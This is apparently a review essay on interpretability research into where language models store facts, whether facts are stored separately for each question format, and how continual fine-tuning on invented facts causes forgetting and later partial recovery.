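$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

$E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) at which the model reliably gives fact $f$ in format $t$. $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the first at which it reliably gives the fact in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the first at which it can handle format $t$ for at least a quarter of the facts. "Reliably" means that the average probability of the correct answer's first token, adjusted for guessing, is above 0.6. Suppose a model can complete "The capital city of France is" from step 80,000 of its training and can handle four-choice questions from step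 99,000. It is then predicted to choose Paris in a four-choice question by step 99,000, and the prediction fails if it first does so at step 200,000.

The developers of OLMo-3 have published many of its checkpoints, so the researchers could follow 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. Testing each fact in six formats gave 1,380 fact-format pairs. They left out 174 pairs in which the fact had first appeared in the format being tested, since there was no earlier success to carry over. They also left out 175 failures in which, by the expected checkpoint, the model had lost either the format or its ability to give the fact elsewhere. This second exclusion removes only failures, so it favours the idea of a single store. Even so, the prediction failed in 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it failed in 50.3% of 1,074 pairs. Raising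 the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 hardly changed the failure rate for the smaller model but lowered it to 33.5% for the larger one.

Some of these failures probably occur because some formats are harder than others. A model that has only weakly learned a fact may be able to pick Paris out of four cities but not produce the name unaided. When a fact had appeared in one of the two formats with answer options, it appeared on time in the other formats in only 3 to 42% of cases, leaving aside true-or-false judgements. For facts that had appeared in sentence completion, the range was 62 to 94%. Elhelo and colleagues note that choosing an answer seems to require less knowledge than producing one.

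Difficulty can't explain all of these failures, because they occur in both directions. At least 6% of the facts that appeared in sentence completion were late in open questions, and at least 16% of those that appeared in open questions were late in sentence completion. If each fact had a single strength and each format a fixed threshold, every fact would appear in the easier format first. Measurement noise may account for some of the exceptions.

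A statistical test of the same idea is harder to interpret. It checked whether the log-probability of a correct answer was the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format. The test rejected this at every checkpoint, and in the final model the particular combination of fact and format explained 23% of the variance. But a model that stores each fact only once could also fail this test, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Strengthening a fact may therefore raise the log-probability a lot in a hard format and hardly at all in an easy one.

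Behaviour often differs even between formats that look much more alike. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) put five questions into one long query and found that accuracy fell from 51% on the first to 30% on the fifth. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tests facts by completion, direct questions and multiple choice, argues that the main bottleneck is recall, not storage. To find out whether a model has one store or several, researchers must look at which parts of the model each format uses.

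### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Elhelo and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that carries one fact in one format. They adapted a method from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), which trains a mask to select parts of a model whose removal suppresses particular knowledge without affecting the rest. Their masks select attention heads and MLP neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP layer computes between its two matrices. When the fact is the capital of France and the format is an open question, the search tries to find components that meet three conditions.

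**Necessity** means the model can't answer without the selected components. The researchers set these components to zero and ask "What is the capital of France?" The probability of "Paris" should fall to chance (0 for an open question, 0.25 for one with four options). When the question offers options, the training also raises the probability of the wrong ones, so that the model still does the task but gets this fact wrong.

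**Sufficiency** means that the components carry enough information to recover the answer. The researchers replace "France" with a meaningless placeholder such as "xx", so the prompt no longer identifies the country. They then restore the selected components' activations from a normal run, as in causal tracing. If the components are sufficient, "Paris" should become likely again. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that passing such a test does not show that the components are necessary, or that no others would have worked.

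**Specificity** means that neither intervention affects anything else. With the components set to zero, the model should still choose Paris in a multiple-choice question and still answer an open question about the capital of Germany. If the prompts for those two questions are corrupted too, restoring the activations should not help with either one.

Another penalty keeps the mask small. For each fact, the researchers trained one mask per format and excluded components already used in an earlier mask. They used only facts that the model already recalled well in every format, and tested the masks on wordings and other facts held out of training.

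The results for official languages in OLMo-2-7B are representative. Setting the selected components to zero cut accuracy on the target fact in the target format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components' activations in a corrupted prompt recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Recovery can exceed 100% because the repaired run may do slightly better than the original. Recovery elsewhere was small.

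The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2-13B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. In Gemma-2-27B, the target format lost between 10 and 93% of its accuracy, and nothing else changed by more than 2%. The separation is far from complete, because a 10% loss is weak evidence that the masked components are necessary, and for official languages, restoring the fill-in-the-blank components also recovered 45% of the accuracy on open questions. The researchers measured separation by combining the target's loss and the damage elsewhere into a score that is 0 when a mask removes its target perfectly and harms nothing else. The score averaged 0.11 for formats in which the model produces an answer and 0.21 for those in which it chooses or judges one. However, the score also rises when a mask fails to suppress its target, so a high score alone does not show that two formats share components.

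Elhelo and colleagues then used the masks to study chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. They tested Gemma-2-9B on the countries of landmarks. Setting a format's own components to zero cut accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing another format's components harmed reasoned answers more. With the most harmful other mask for each fact, accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% for reasoned ones. They infer that reasoning draws on the components of several formats, which lets the model compensate when one format's components are missing.

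That is plausible, since the reasoning may state the fact in a full sentence, and the model can then copy its final answer from that sentence. But some of the extra damage may come from the length of the response, since a longer response gives the missing components more opportunities to cause an error.

### Could a shared store produce separate masks?

A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons might find suitable sets even if the model does not store facts separately. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) argues that even an untrained network should contain a subnetwork that performs well, because it has so many subnetworks. For this reason, *Break It Down* (2023) repeated its mask training on randomly initialized networks as a control.

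Elhelo and colleagues reply that they tested their masks on wordings and facts that the search had not used. This rules out masks that only fit the training prompts, but not masks that rely on stable, incidental differences between formats. Suppose one neuron adds 3 points to the score of "Paris" in both an open question and a multiple-choice question, and another adds 1 point in the open question but subtracts 3 in the multiple-choice one. Setting both neurons to zero lowers the score by 4 points in the open question and leaves it unchanged in the multiple-choice one. The pair passes the specificity test, although the first neuron contributes equally to both formats. New wordings would not reveal this, because the formats are the same in training and testing. Leaving a whole format out of the training would be a harder test.

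The lack of overlap between the masks is even weaker evidence, because sets of components that barely overlap can carry out the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the connections that GPT-2 needs to work out which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. They penalized their search for reusing connections it had already selected, and it found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each did the task perfectly with the rest of the model's connections set to zero. The sets had only 96 connections in common, 4.1% of the connections in either set. Both sets did the same task, so separate stores for separate formats can't explain the low overlap.

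Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar for facts, in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. He selected 12 neurons for each two-step question, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. Replacing their activations with those from a simpler question about the main character often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 activations changed the answer, two non-overlapping groups of these neurons were each enough to change it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown in small networks that standard interpretability criteria do not single out one explanation.

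Elhelo and colleagues' main experiment forced the masks apart, so they repeated it without that rule. The new masks passed the tests about as well and still hardly overlapped, so the rule had not created the separation. Of the neurons in at least one of two masks for the same fact, an average of 5% were in both, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. But the specificity penalty was still in place. It makes the search less likely to select neurons that several formats need, so some of the separation still comes from the method.

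A comparison within one format is missing. If two masks trained separately on the same fact in the same format also shared only about 5% of their neurons, the low overlap between formats could not be attributed to the difference in format. Elhelo and colleagues leave the question of how many such sets of neurons exist to future work.

Their masks do withstand another objection, that setting neurons to zero can remove something the answer needs but that has nothing to do with the fact. Yavuz demonstrated this with 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every country. Neurons like these would fail the specificity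 test, since removing them would also harm answers about other countries, and restoring them could not recover which country a corrupted prompt was about.

### A stored fact or a route to it?

The masks might still have identified how a model retrieves a fact rather than where it stores it. Elhelo and colleagues consider one version of this possibility, in which all formats share a store but each has its own machinery for reading it. Damaging one format's machinery should then harm every fact in that format, and damaging the place where a fact is stored should harm that fact in every format. Their masks had neither effect. They add that any machinery specific to both a fact and a format already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction between storage and readout no longer matters to their conclusion.

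Whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each question format matters for updates. A library might have one copy of a book, listed in one catalogue by author and in another by subject. If the author card is removed, readers can't find the book by author, but they can still find it by subject, and other books are unaffected. Putting the card back lets readers find the book by author again. The card therefore passes the three tests, for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, but it only identifies the book and does not contain its text. Correcting an error in the text means changing one book, however many cards there are. If a model works like this, an edit to the shared store could change the answer in every format, but if it has a separate copy for each format, an update has to change every copy.

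There is evidence that some steps in recalling a fact are shared. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, the source of the placeholder method, looked for single neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found such a neuron for 131 of 200 well-known entities, nearly always in the first six layers. Reversing the neuron's activation suppressed facts about that entity and left facts about other entities largely intact. They also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron at that position. When the right answer had been in the model's top five with the name, it returned to the top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested.

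The masks of Elhelo and colleagues would tend to leave out a neuron that gives access to facts about Barack Obama across different questions, because their method looks for what is particular to each format. It therefore can't measure how much the formats have in common. The comparison by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, which did not penalize sharing, found considerable overlap. For facts that models got right in both a short and a long answer, the attention heads and MLP layers needed for the two overlapped by 0.316 on average, compared with 0.272 for facts they got right in only one. These figures are not comparable with the 5% for neurons, because whole layers are much larger units and overlap more easily.

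The specificity test mostly checks the same kind of fact about other subjects, such as the capital of Germany. It does not check other facts about France, except in a control used with some two-step questions. A mask for France's capital may therefore pick out components that the model uses for open questions about France in general.

### Answers held in the embedding

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) questions the view, found in ROME and related work, that the MLP is a lookup table for facts. According to the paper, the embedding of "France" already contains a representation of "Paris", along with the answers to other questions about France, and the MLP only selects the answer to the question being asked.

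In a simple case, each answer has its own code of zeros and ones, and the embedding of "France" is the code for "Paris" followed by the code for "French". When the question asks for the capital, the MLP subtracts a large number from every entry in the second half. ReLU turns the resulting negative numbers into zeros, leaving only the code for "Paris". The same operation works for every country, so the MLP doesn't have to store facts about any of them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects in this way, with embeddings whose length grows only as $R \log N$. The total number of parameters is about the same as in a lookup table, but most of them are in the embeddings.

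Gradient descent produced a similar solution. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on up to 16 random facts about each of 4,096 subjects. A linear map could then recover each answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly, provided the embeddings were large enough.

To check that the MLP contained no facts, the researchers froze the trained model and drew a new set of random answers. For each subject, they used the linear maps to calculate an embedding from which the new answers could be read, and put these embeddings into the model. The frozen MLP retrieved the new answers with substantial accuracy, which it could not have done if it had stored the original ones. In a control experiment, the researchers had kept the embeddings at random values throughout the original training, so the model had to store its facts in other weights. Replacing the embeddings in this model gave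 accuracy close to chance.

The two kinds of model also make different mistakes when their embeddings are too small for all the facts. With trained embeddings of length 48, the model got 59% of questions right, and 84% of its errors were correct answers to another question about the same subject, like giving France's language when asked for its capital. In a model with fixed random embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind.

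It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models, because the experiments used a single layer, one token per subject and random facts with no regularities to exploit. The control also shows that the same architecture can store facts elsewhere if training can't change the embeddings. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) report nearly the reverse of the frozen-MLP experiment in *MLPs are Hebbians*. They trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed MLP that already contained facts about who wrote which books. Replacing that MLP with a new one changed 10% of the facts almost perfectly, with the rest of the transformer left unchanged. Together, the two experiments show that a transformer can store facts in either its embeddings or its MLP, but they don't show where a pretrained model stores them.

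Ravfogel and colleagues used linear probes to look for facts about a subject in five pretrained models. The probes could often read these facts from the activations at the last token of the subject's name, most easily 50 to 80% of the way through the layers. Probes on the embeddings were partly successful, but clearly less so. Their account predicts this if the early layers build up the representation of a subject. But probes on later layers would also find the facts if middle MLP layers look them up and add them to the residual stream, as the ROME paper proposed.

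### Where an update would land

The accounts differ on what someone would have to change in the model to make it name a different capital for France, and on which other answers might change as a result.

| Where the model holds the fact | What has to change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In an MLP lookup shared by all formats | The MLP's response to the key for France | Facts with overlapping keys change too |
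| In the embedding of "France", or a representation built from it | The part of it that encodes the capital | Other facts about France change too |
| In separate components for each format | The components for every format | Formats that the update misses keep the old answer |

If the MLP only selects answers, changing it would be a poor way to correct a single fact, because the change could affect the answers to the same question about every country.

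Fine-tuning can harm one format more than another. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning cut accuracy on open trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8% but barely changed it on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. When the researchers scored the correct answers directly instead of letting the model write its own, the first token of the correct answer still ranked near the top. The model therefore still stored many of the facts it failed to state. This is consistent with separate components for each format, but also with a shared store if fine-tuning damaged the route that open questions use to reach it.

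An update may also store a new fact in a different part of the model from the old one. In the control experiment of Ravfogel and colleagues, freezing the embeddings made a model store its facts elsewhere. Fine-tuning a pretrained model with its embeddings frozen could likewise leave the old capital in the embedding of "France" and write the new one into later layers.

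## Twenty invented facts learned one after another

A company that wants to keep its model up to date has to keep teaching it new facts. O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, studied this with invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. O'Neill trained a LoRA correction for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next one.

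After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered between 1% and 46% of the questions about the earlier ones, depending on the training method. The forgotten facts left a measurable trace in the weights, but it is uncertain whether this trace means that any knowledge of them survived.

### Reciting a fact and using it

O'Neill mainly compared two ways of teaching a fact. With repeated statements, the model trained repeatedly on the same sentence in two simple framings. With varied examples, it trained on 24 texts per fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with normal expectations. The table shows how well the model answered five types of question right after learning a single fact, averaged over 247 facts. The original model, without the fact, got 1 to 7% right.

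| Question type | Example | Repeated statements | Varied examples | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | State Zorvathine's unusual temperature property. | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| Paraphrase | What phase change happens below −10 °C? | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Application | How would you liquefy a solid sample? | 52% | 73% | 91% |
| Composition | Could a solid Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen without melting? | 40% | 60% | 83% |
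| Counterfactual | Would cooling solid Zorvathine make it melt or freeze? | 23% | 50% | 75% |

To answer the composition question, the model has to combine the new fact with one it already stores, that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. In the counterfactual question, the new fact conflicts with how metals normally behave, so the answer depends on which of the two the model uses. Repeated statements worked better when the model only had to restate the new fact, and worse when it had to use that fact. Training longer on the same sentence did not help. Accuracy on counterfactual questions stayed between 21 and 23% whether the model trained for 24 steps or 192.

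O'Neill graded every answer twice to measure this gap. Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asks for, while lenient grading also accepts a fact that implies it. If the model answers the question about the container with "Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C", it passes only the lenient grading. In a controlled comparison on 32 facts, lenient scores were 27.4 points higher than strict ones after training on repeated statements. The difference fell to 5.4 points after training on 24 different restatements, although none of them drew a conclusion from the fact. Training on examples of the fact in use gave lower scores than these restatements, so varying the prompts seems to matter more than showing how the fact applies.

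Rewording the questions can also close the gap. When O'Neill changed the counterfactual questions to mention the normal behaviour and ask what happens instead, accuracy after repeated statements rose from 23% to 99%. The model could then answer correctly just by reciting the statement.

The gap also appears with real facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that were mostly new to the models. One fact was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos, and another was that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. Afterwards the models recalled about 99% of the single facts, but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of questions that needed two of them, such as which drug targets genes expressed in embryos. Shah, Ghazi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models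 Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, describe the same weakness with synthetic facts.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether the models held the information these answers required. While a model processed a two-step question, they copied its activations at the name of the first entity from one layer to another. This added no new information, but it raised accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, including from 12% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying from early or late layers into middle ones worked best. The researchers suggest that the model stores the fact but does not make it available in the layers that do the reasoning.

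These gains are an upper bound, because a question counted as recovered if copying activations between any pair of layers worked, and a model with 28 layers has 784 pairs. In a control test on Qwen2.5-7B, copying activations from an unrelated question raised accuracy to only 19%, but they were always copied into the same layer they came from, which gave far fewer chances to succeed.

Dai and colleagues avoided this problem with a training method based on the same idea. During fine-tuning, they pulled the activations in a middle layer towards those in a later one, then tested the model without copying. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with smaller gains in two LLaMA models. Where in the model the information becomes available therefore explains part of the gap, but the models still failed most two-step questions. It may explain less of the gap for Zorvathine.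 O'Neill also tried patching activations and swapping parts of the model, which gained at most 5.9 points.

### What remained after twenty facts

With repeated statements, the model correctly answered 65% of questions about a fact just after learning it, and 1% after learning all twenty facts. With varied examples, it still correctly answered 46% after all twenty. These figures exclude the counterfactual questions. In a longer run on another set of facts, retention with varied examples levelled off at 25 to 28% after a hundred facts.

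Context distillation gave results in between. In this method, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt serves as the teacher, and the model learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the fact. Retention was about 14% when the model trained on answers the teacher had written in advance, and about 30% when it trained on answers it wrote itself. By the twentieth fact, 35 to 46% of the outputs from models trained this way had fallen into repetitive loops, apparently because each updated model served as the teacher for the next fact and errors accumulated. In a separate experiment with a different training budget, O'Neill kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and retention rose from 21% to 54% without any loss of general ability.

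Training on repeated statements damaged the model's general ability as well as its recall of earlier facts. Scores on general tests, including mathematics and multiple choice, fell from about 80% to between 3 and 37%. A model this damaged would do badly on almost any question. Reducing the training to 24 steps per fact kept the general score at 54%, but retention was still only 6%, so forgetting does not depend on a near-total collapse in general ability.

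Another experiment suggests that this collapse nevertheless accounts for much of the forgetting. O'Neill trained the model on the same repeated sentences but added a penalty for changing its other predictions. The drop in general test scores shrank from 66 points to 5, and retention rose from 1% to 36%. With the penalty, the model learned the new facts less well, correctly answering 49% of questions about each one immediately after training, but it kept most of what it had learned.

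O'Neill chose facts that contradict ordinary expectations so that the model could not guess the answers. A second set of facts included neutral ones, such as that a mineral takes its name from the basin where it was first mined. On this set, retention was 31 to 49% with varied examples and 1 to 7% with repeated statements, so the advantage of varied examples does not depend on the contradiction. Retention was 12.3 points lower for neutral facts than for contradictory ones. This difference was statistically uncertain, but it gives no sign that contradictory facts are easier to lose because the model can revert to what it learned earlier. In both sets, all the facts were single sentences about things that don't exist.

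### The later lessons did the damage

Each of these runs used one teaching method for all its facts. Varied examples might have made the earlier facts more durable or the later lessons less harmful. To distinguish these effects, O'Neill taught 24 facts by each method, then ten other facts, again by each method. The comparison used only questions that the model could answer immediately after learning the earlier fact by either method.

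| How the model learned the earlier fact | Later facts taught by repeated statements | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% retained | 47.8% retained |
| Varied examples | 7.8% retained | 44.2% retained |

Changing the later lessons from repeated statements to varied examples improved retention of the earlier fact by 37.6 points on average. Using varied examples to teach the earlier fact itself lowered retention by 2.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −9.2 to 4.1, so there may have been no effect. Varied examples do let the model answer more kinds of question at the start, but the comparison was designed to exclude that advantage.

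Similarly, in the two-weight memory, the damage to the French fact depends on the error and the key of the later lesson. Repeated statements may be so harmful because nothing in them teaches the model when not to produce the sentence. In a separate test, after a single repeated-statement lesson, the model recited that sentence in reply to every question about other facts in its prompt. In terms of the associative memory, the new sentence had acquired a key that matched almost any question.

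The experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that repeated statements changed the weights more than varied lessons did. O'Neill gave both kinds of lesson the same number of training steps but did not equalize the size of the weight changes. When the fact was in the prompt, accuracy was 45.5 points lower after repeated statements than after varied later lessons. That gap is larger than the 37.6-point gap for stored facts, so the repeated statements may have damaged question answering in general rather than the old facts specifically. Excluding questions that triggered repetitive output left the stored-fact gap almost unchanged, at 36.8 points, but a damaged model can also give wrong answers without repeating itself.

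### Separating the updates did not clearly help

O-LoRA, a variant of LoRA, penalizes overlap between each new correction and the earlier ones. This should reduce forgetting if overlap causes it, but O-LoRA did not clearly improve retention in O'Neill's test. The corrections hardly overlapped to begin with, and O-LoRA only reduced the measured overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026), a small study of image classification, also found no detectable benefit from O-LoRA when ordinary LoRA already kept the updates about as far apart as O-LoRA did.

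These results show that a model can forget facts even when its updates are almost completely separate, which rules out the simplest version of the overlap account. They don't show whether O-LoRA helps when updates overlap strongly.

A more careful version of the claim still holds, because the memory's formula depends on the overlap between keys, not between updates. Suppose the correction for one fact responds only to the first of two activations, and the correction for a later fact responds only to the second. The two corrections don't overlap, but if a question about the earlier fact produces the activations (0.8, 0.6), both corrections apply and the later one changes the answer.

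The keys can also move. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, splits the change in a layer's response to an old input into two parts:

$$Y_t - Y_i = K_i\,(W_t - W_i) + (K_t - K_i)\,W_t$$

$K_i$ and $W_i$ are the layer's inputs (its keys) and weights just after the model learned the old material, and $K_t$ and $W_t$ are the same after later training. The first part comes from changes to this layer's weights. The second comes from changes to earlier layers, which make the same question reach this layer as a different key. Keeping a layer's updates away from its old keys controls only the first part. When Wu trained models on seven tasks in sequence, the more the activations for a task's inputs had moved since the model learned it, the more the model tended to forget that task (rank correlation 0.85).

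O'Neill also tested protecting the old facts directly, by estimating which part of each update would increase the error on questions about them and removing that part. This improved retention by 1.4 points, less than the 1.8 points from removing a random part of the same size. The method may have protected too little because it used only one question per earlier fact, and a model can answer one kind of question about a fact but fail on another.

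The estimate had a correlation of 0.795 with the immediate effect of the next update, but of −0.258 with how much the model had forgotten after fifteen more facts. "Error times overlap" therefore describes a single step fairly well, but the overlaps probably change so much over many steps that an early measurement can't predict the outcome. This test covered only five earlier facts.

### A trace in the log-probability

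O'Neill looked for traces of the forgotten facts by measuring how probable the model found the original sentence at three times: before learning it, right after learning it, and after all twenty facts. The retained share of the gain is

$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{end}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}{\log p_{\text{learned}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the log-probability of the sentence about Zorvathine is −60 before training, −5 right after it and −22 at the end. The sentence gained 55 and kept 38 of that, so $R$ is 0.69, or 69%. This was also the median for facts that the model learned from repeated statements and then completely forgot, meaning it failed every question about them. Training on twenty sentences of one kind also makes other sentences of that kind more probable, including some the model has never seen, and correcting for this reduced the median to 57%. For facts taught with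 varied examples, the median was 79%, or 67% after correction, but the model had completely forgotten only three of those facts.

After training on repeated statements, 225 of 327 wrong answers about forgotten facts (68.8%) contained content from a fact taught later, compared with 1% after training on varied examples. O'Neill describes this fact in one place as the newest and in another only as a later one. O'Neill concludes that later lessons redirect the questions that used to lead to the old fact, but that the old fact remains stored.

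Because the scale is logarithmic, a retained share of 69% can still mean a large drop in probability. In the example, the sentence is about 24 million times less probable than right after the model learned it, though still far more probable than before. The measure also covers the whole sentence, including the invented name, so some of the remaining gain could come from the model having learned to spell "Zorvathine" and to expect a metal, without retaining anything about its melting point. Wu warns more generally that we can't infer from likelihood whether a model will generate the right answer.

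O'Neill asked again about the 54 forgotten facts from the repeated-statement runs, using questions that hinted at the contrast with normal behaviour, and the model answered none of them. But the model was in such bad condition that it got only 14% of questions right even with the facts in its prompt, so this failure doesn't show that the facts were gone. In the runs with varied examples, putting the facts in the prompt brought accuracy back to between 77 and 80%. The model could therefore still use a fact it was given, but a model that had never learned the fact could have done the same.

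Relearning would be better evidence, since networks often relearn lost items faster than they learn new ones. Here, however, one forgotten fact used up the entire training budget, while a new fact took eight steps. O'Neill suggests that the model first had to displace the newer content it was giving in answer to questions about the old fact. This is possible, but slow relearning of a single fact is weak evidence for any account, and it doesn't support the idea that the model still held a usable memory that training could restore.

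*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) is more pessimistic, finding that training on new individuals rapidly corrupts the associative memories in feedforward layers. A partly corrupted memory could still leave the original sentence more probable than before, so O'Neill's measurements fit this account too. If a fact came back without further training on it, that would be stronger evidence that it had only been hidden. Palit and colleagues observed this in a transformer they trained on a controlled set of facts.

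## New biographies that hide old ones

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts about invented people until it recalled all of them, then fine-tuned it on facts about other invented people. After about 50 steps, its recall of one group of the old facts had fallen to 12%. Recall then partly recovered without further training on those facts. The researchers attribute the initial drop to a shift from fine-tuning that affects all the old facts at once, and the lasting loss to small changes that differ from fact to fact.

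### Four groups of invented people

Each person has a unique three-part name. The texts give six attributes for everyone: birth year, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and work city. Each attribute has between 127 and 221 possible values. The training sentences state a fact in 20 different phrasings, and five more are kept for testing.

The researchers randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, one for group A and one for group B. If Boston falls in group A's half and Madrid in group B's, only people in group A can come from Boston and only people in group B can come from Madrid.

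| Group | People | Where their answers come from | When the model trains on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | First half | Pretraining |
| B | 2,000 | Second half | Pretraining |
| B′ | 500 | Second half | Fine-tuning, in one run |
| C | 500 | Both halves | Fine-tuning, in a separate run |

Fine-tuning on C made recall of both A and B decline slowly and steadily. Fine-tuning on B′ had little early effect on B, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. The transformer in the main experiment had no MLP layers, which is unusual for a study of factual memory. In a version with MLP layers, recall of A fell to 53% at step 30, returned to 93%, and later declined to 75%.

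The fine-tuning texts contain nothing about the people in A, so the answers that came back must have been in the weights throughout. Even at the lowest point, the main model ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts in A. Asked about someone from Boston, it might name Madrid, but it would usually still rank Boston above every other city in A's half.

### One push for every old fact

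To explain this, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory in which every key has a shared part and a part of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for all facts, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how alike the keys are. Real prompts are also alike, since all questions about a hometown use similar words. A matrix $W_1$ turns the key into a hidden state $h = W_1k$, normalization rescales this state, and a second matrix turns the result into a score for each answer.

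When we multiply two keys, their shared parts contribute $\sqrt{\alpha}\times\sqrt{\alpha} = \alpha$. Their own parts contribute very little, because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. Every new key therefore overlaps with every old key by about $\alpha$. As in the two-weight memory, each new fact changes an old one by its error times the overlap of their keys, so training moves the hidden state of an old fact $a$ at the rate

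$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

Here $n_B$ is the number of new facts, $\delta_b$ is the error of new fact $b$ measured at its hidden state, and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average of these errors. The expression on the right is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same way.

For this to hide group A, the errors must share a direction that favours other answers. When fine-tuning on B′ starts, the model spreads its guesses about unknown people over both halves, but all the correct answers are in the second half. Every error therefore includes a push towards the second half.

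Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. A negative first number makes answers in the first half more likely, and a positive one makes answers in the second half more likely. The second number identifies the answer within its half. Four new facts have the errors (−0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the key of one old fact might overlap with their keys by 0.56, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.45. The errors, weighted by these overlaps, average (−0.40, 0.024). Training moves against the error, so a step of size 0.5 moves the old fact's hidden state by (0.2, −0.012).

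If the old state was (−0.5, 0.4), three such steps take it to (0.1, 0.364). The model now favours the second half, but the second number, which identifies the answer, has hardly changed. For another old fact with slightly different overlaps, each step would also raise the first number by about 0.2, but it might raise the second number a little instead of lowering it. The common shift is the movement that all the old states share, and the fact-specific drift is the small remainder.

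If the second and third new facts instead had answers in the first half, so that their errors began with +0.8, the push of 0.2 would shrink to 0.002. In the researchers' simulation, drawing the new answers from both halves still moved the old states together almost as far, but the push towards the second half was about ten times weaker. This weaker push is why fine-tuning on C causes no sudden collapse.

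### Why training takes the push back

Because of normalization, a growing shift shrinks everything else in a hidden state. If the part that belongs to one fact has length 1 and a shift at right angles to it has length 1.1, the whole state has length 1.49, and normalization reduces the fact's part to 67% of its earlier size. Two states that share this shift, and whose own parts are at right angles to each other, would have a cosine similarity of 0.55. These figures are close to those in the simulation by Palit and colleagues, where the individual parts lost about a third of their size and the average similarity between old states rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

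The new facts undergo the same shift. At first this helps them, because the model starts out confidently wrong about the new people and the shift weakens those wrong guesses. Later, their individual parts begin to point to the right answers, and the shift gets in the way. Gradient descent then shrinks it to improve the predictions about the new people, and this frees the old facts as well. The researchers derived an approximate equation for the length of the shift, $s$:

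$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the length of a state's individual part and $d$ is the number of entries in the state. The shared margin, $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The individual margin, $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$, measures this for the individual parts.

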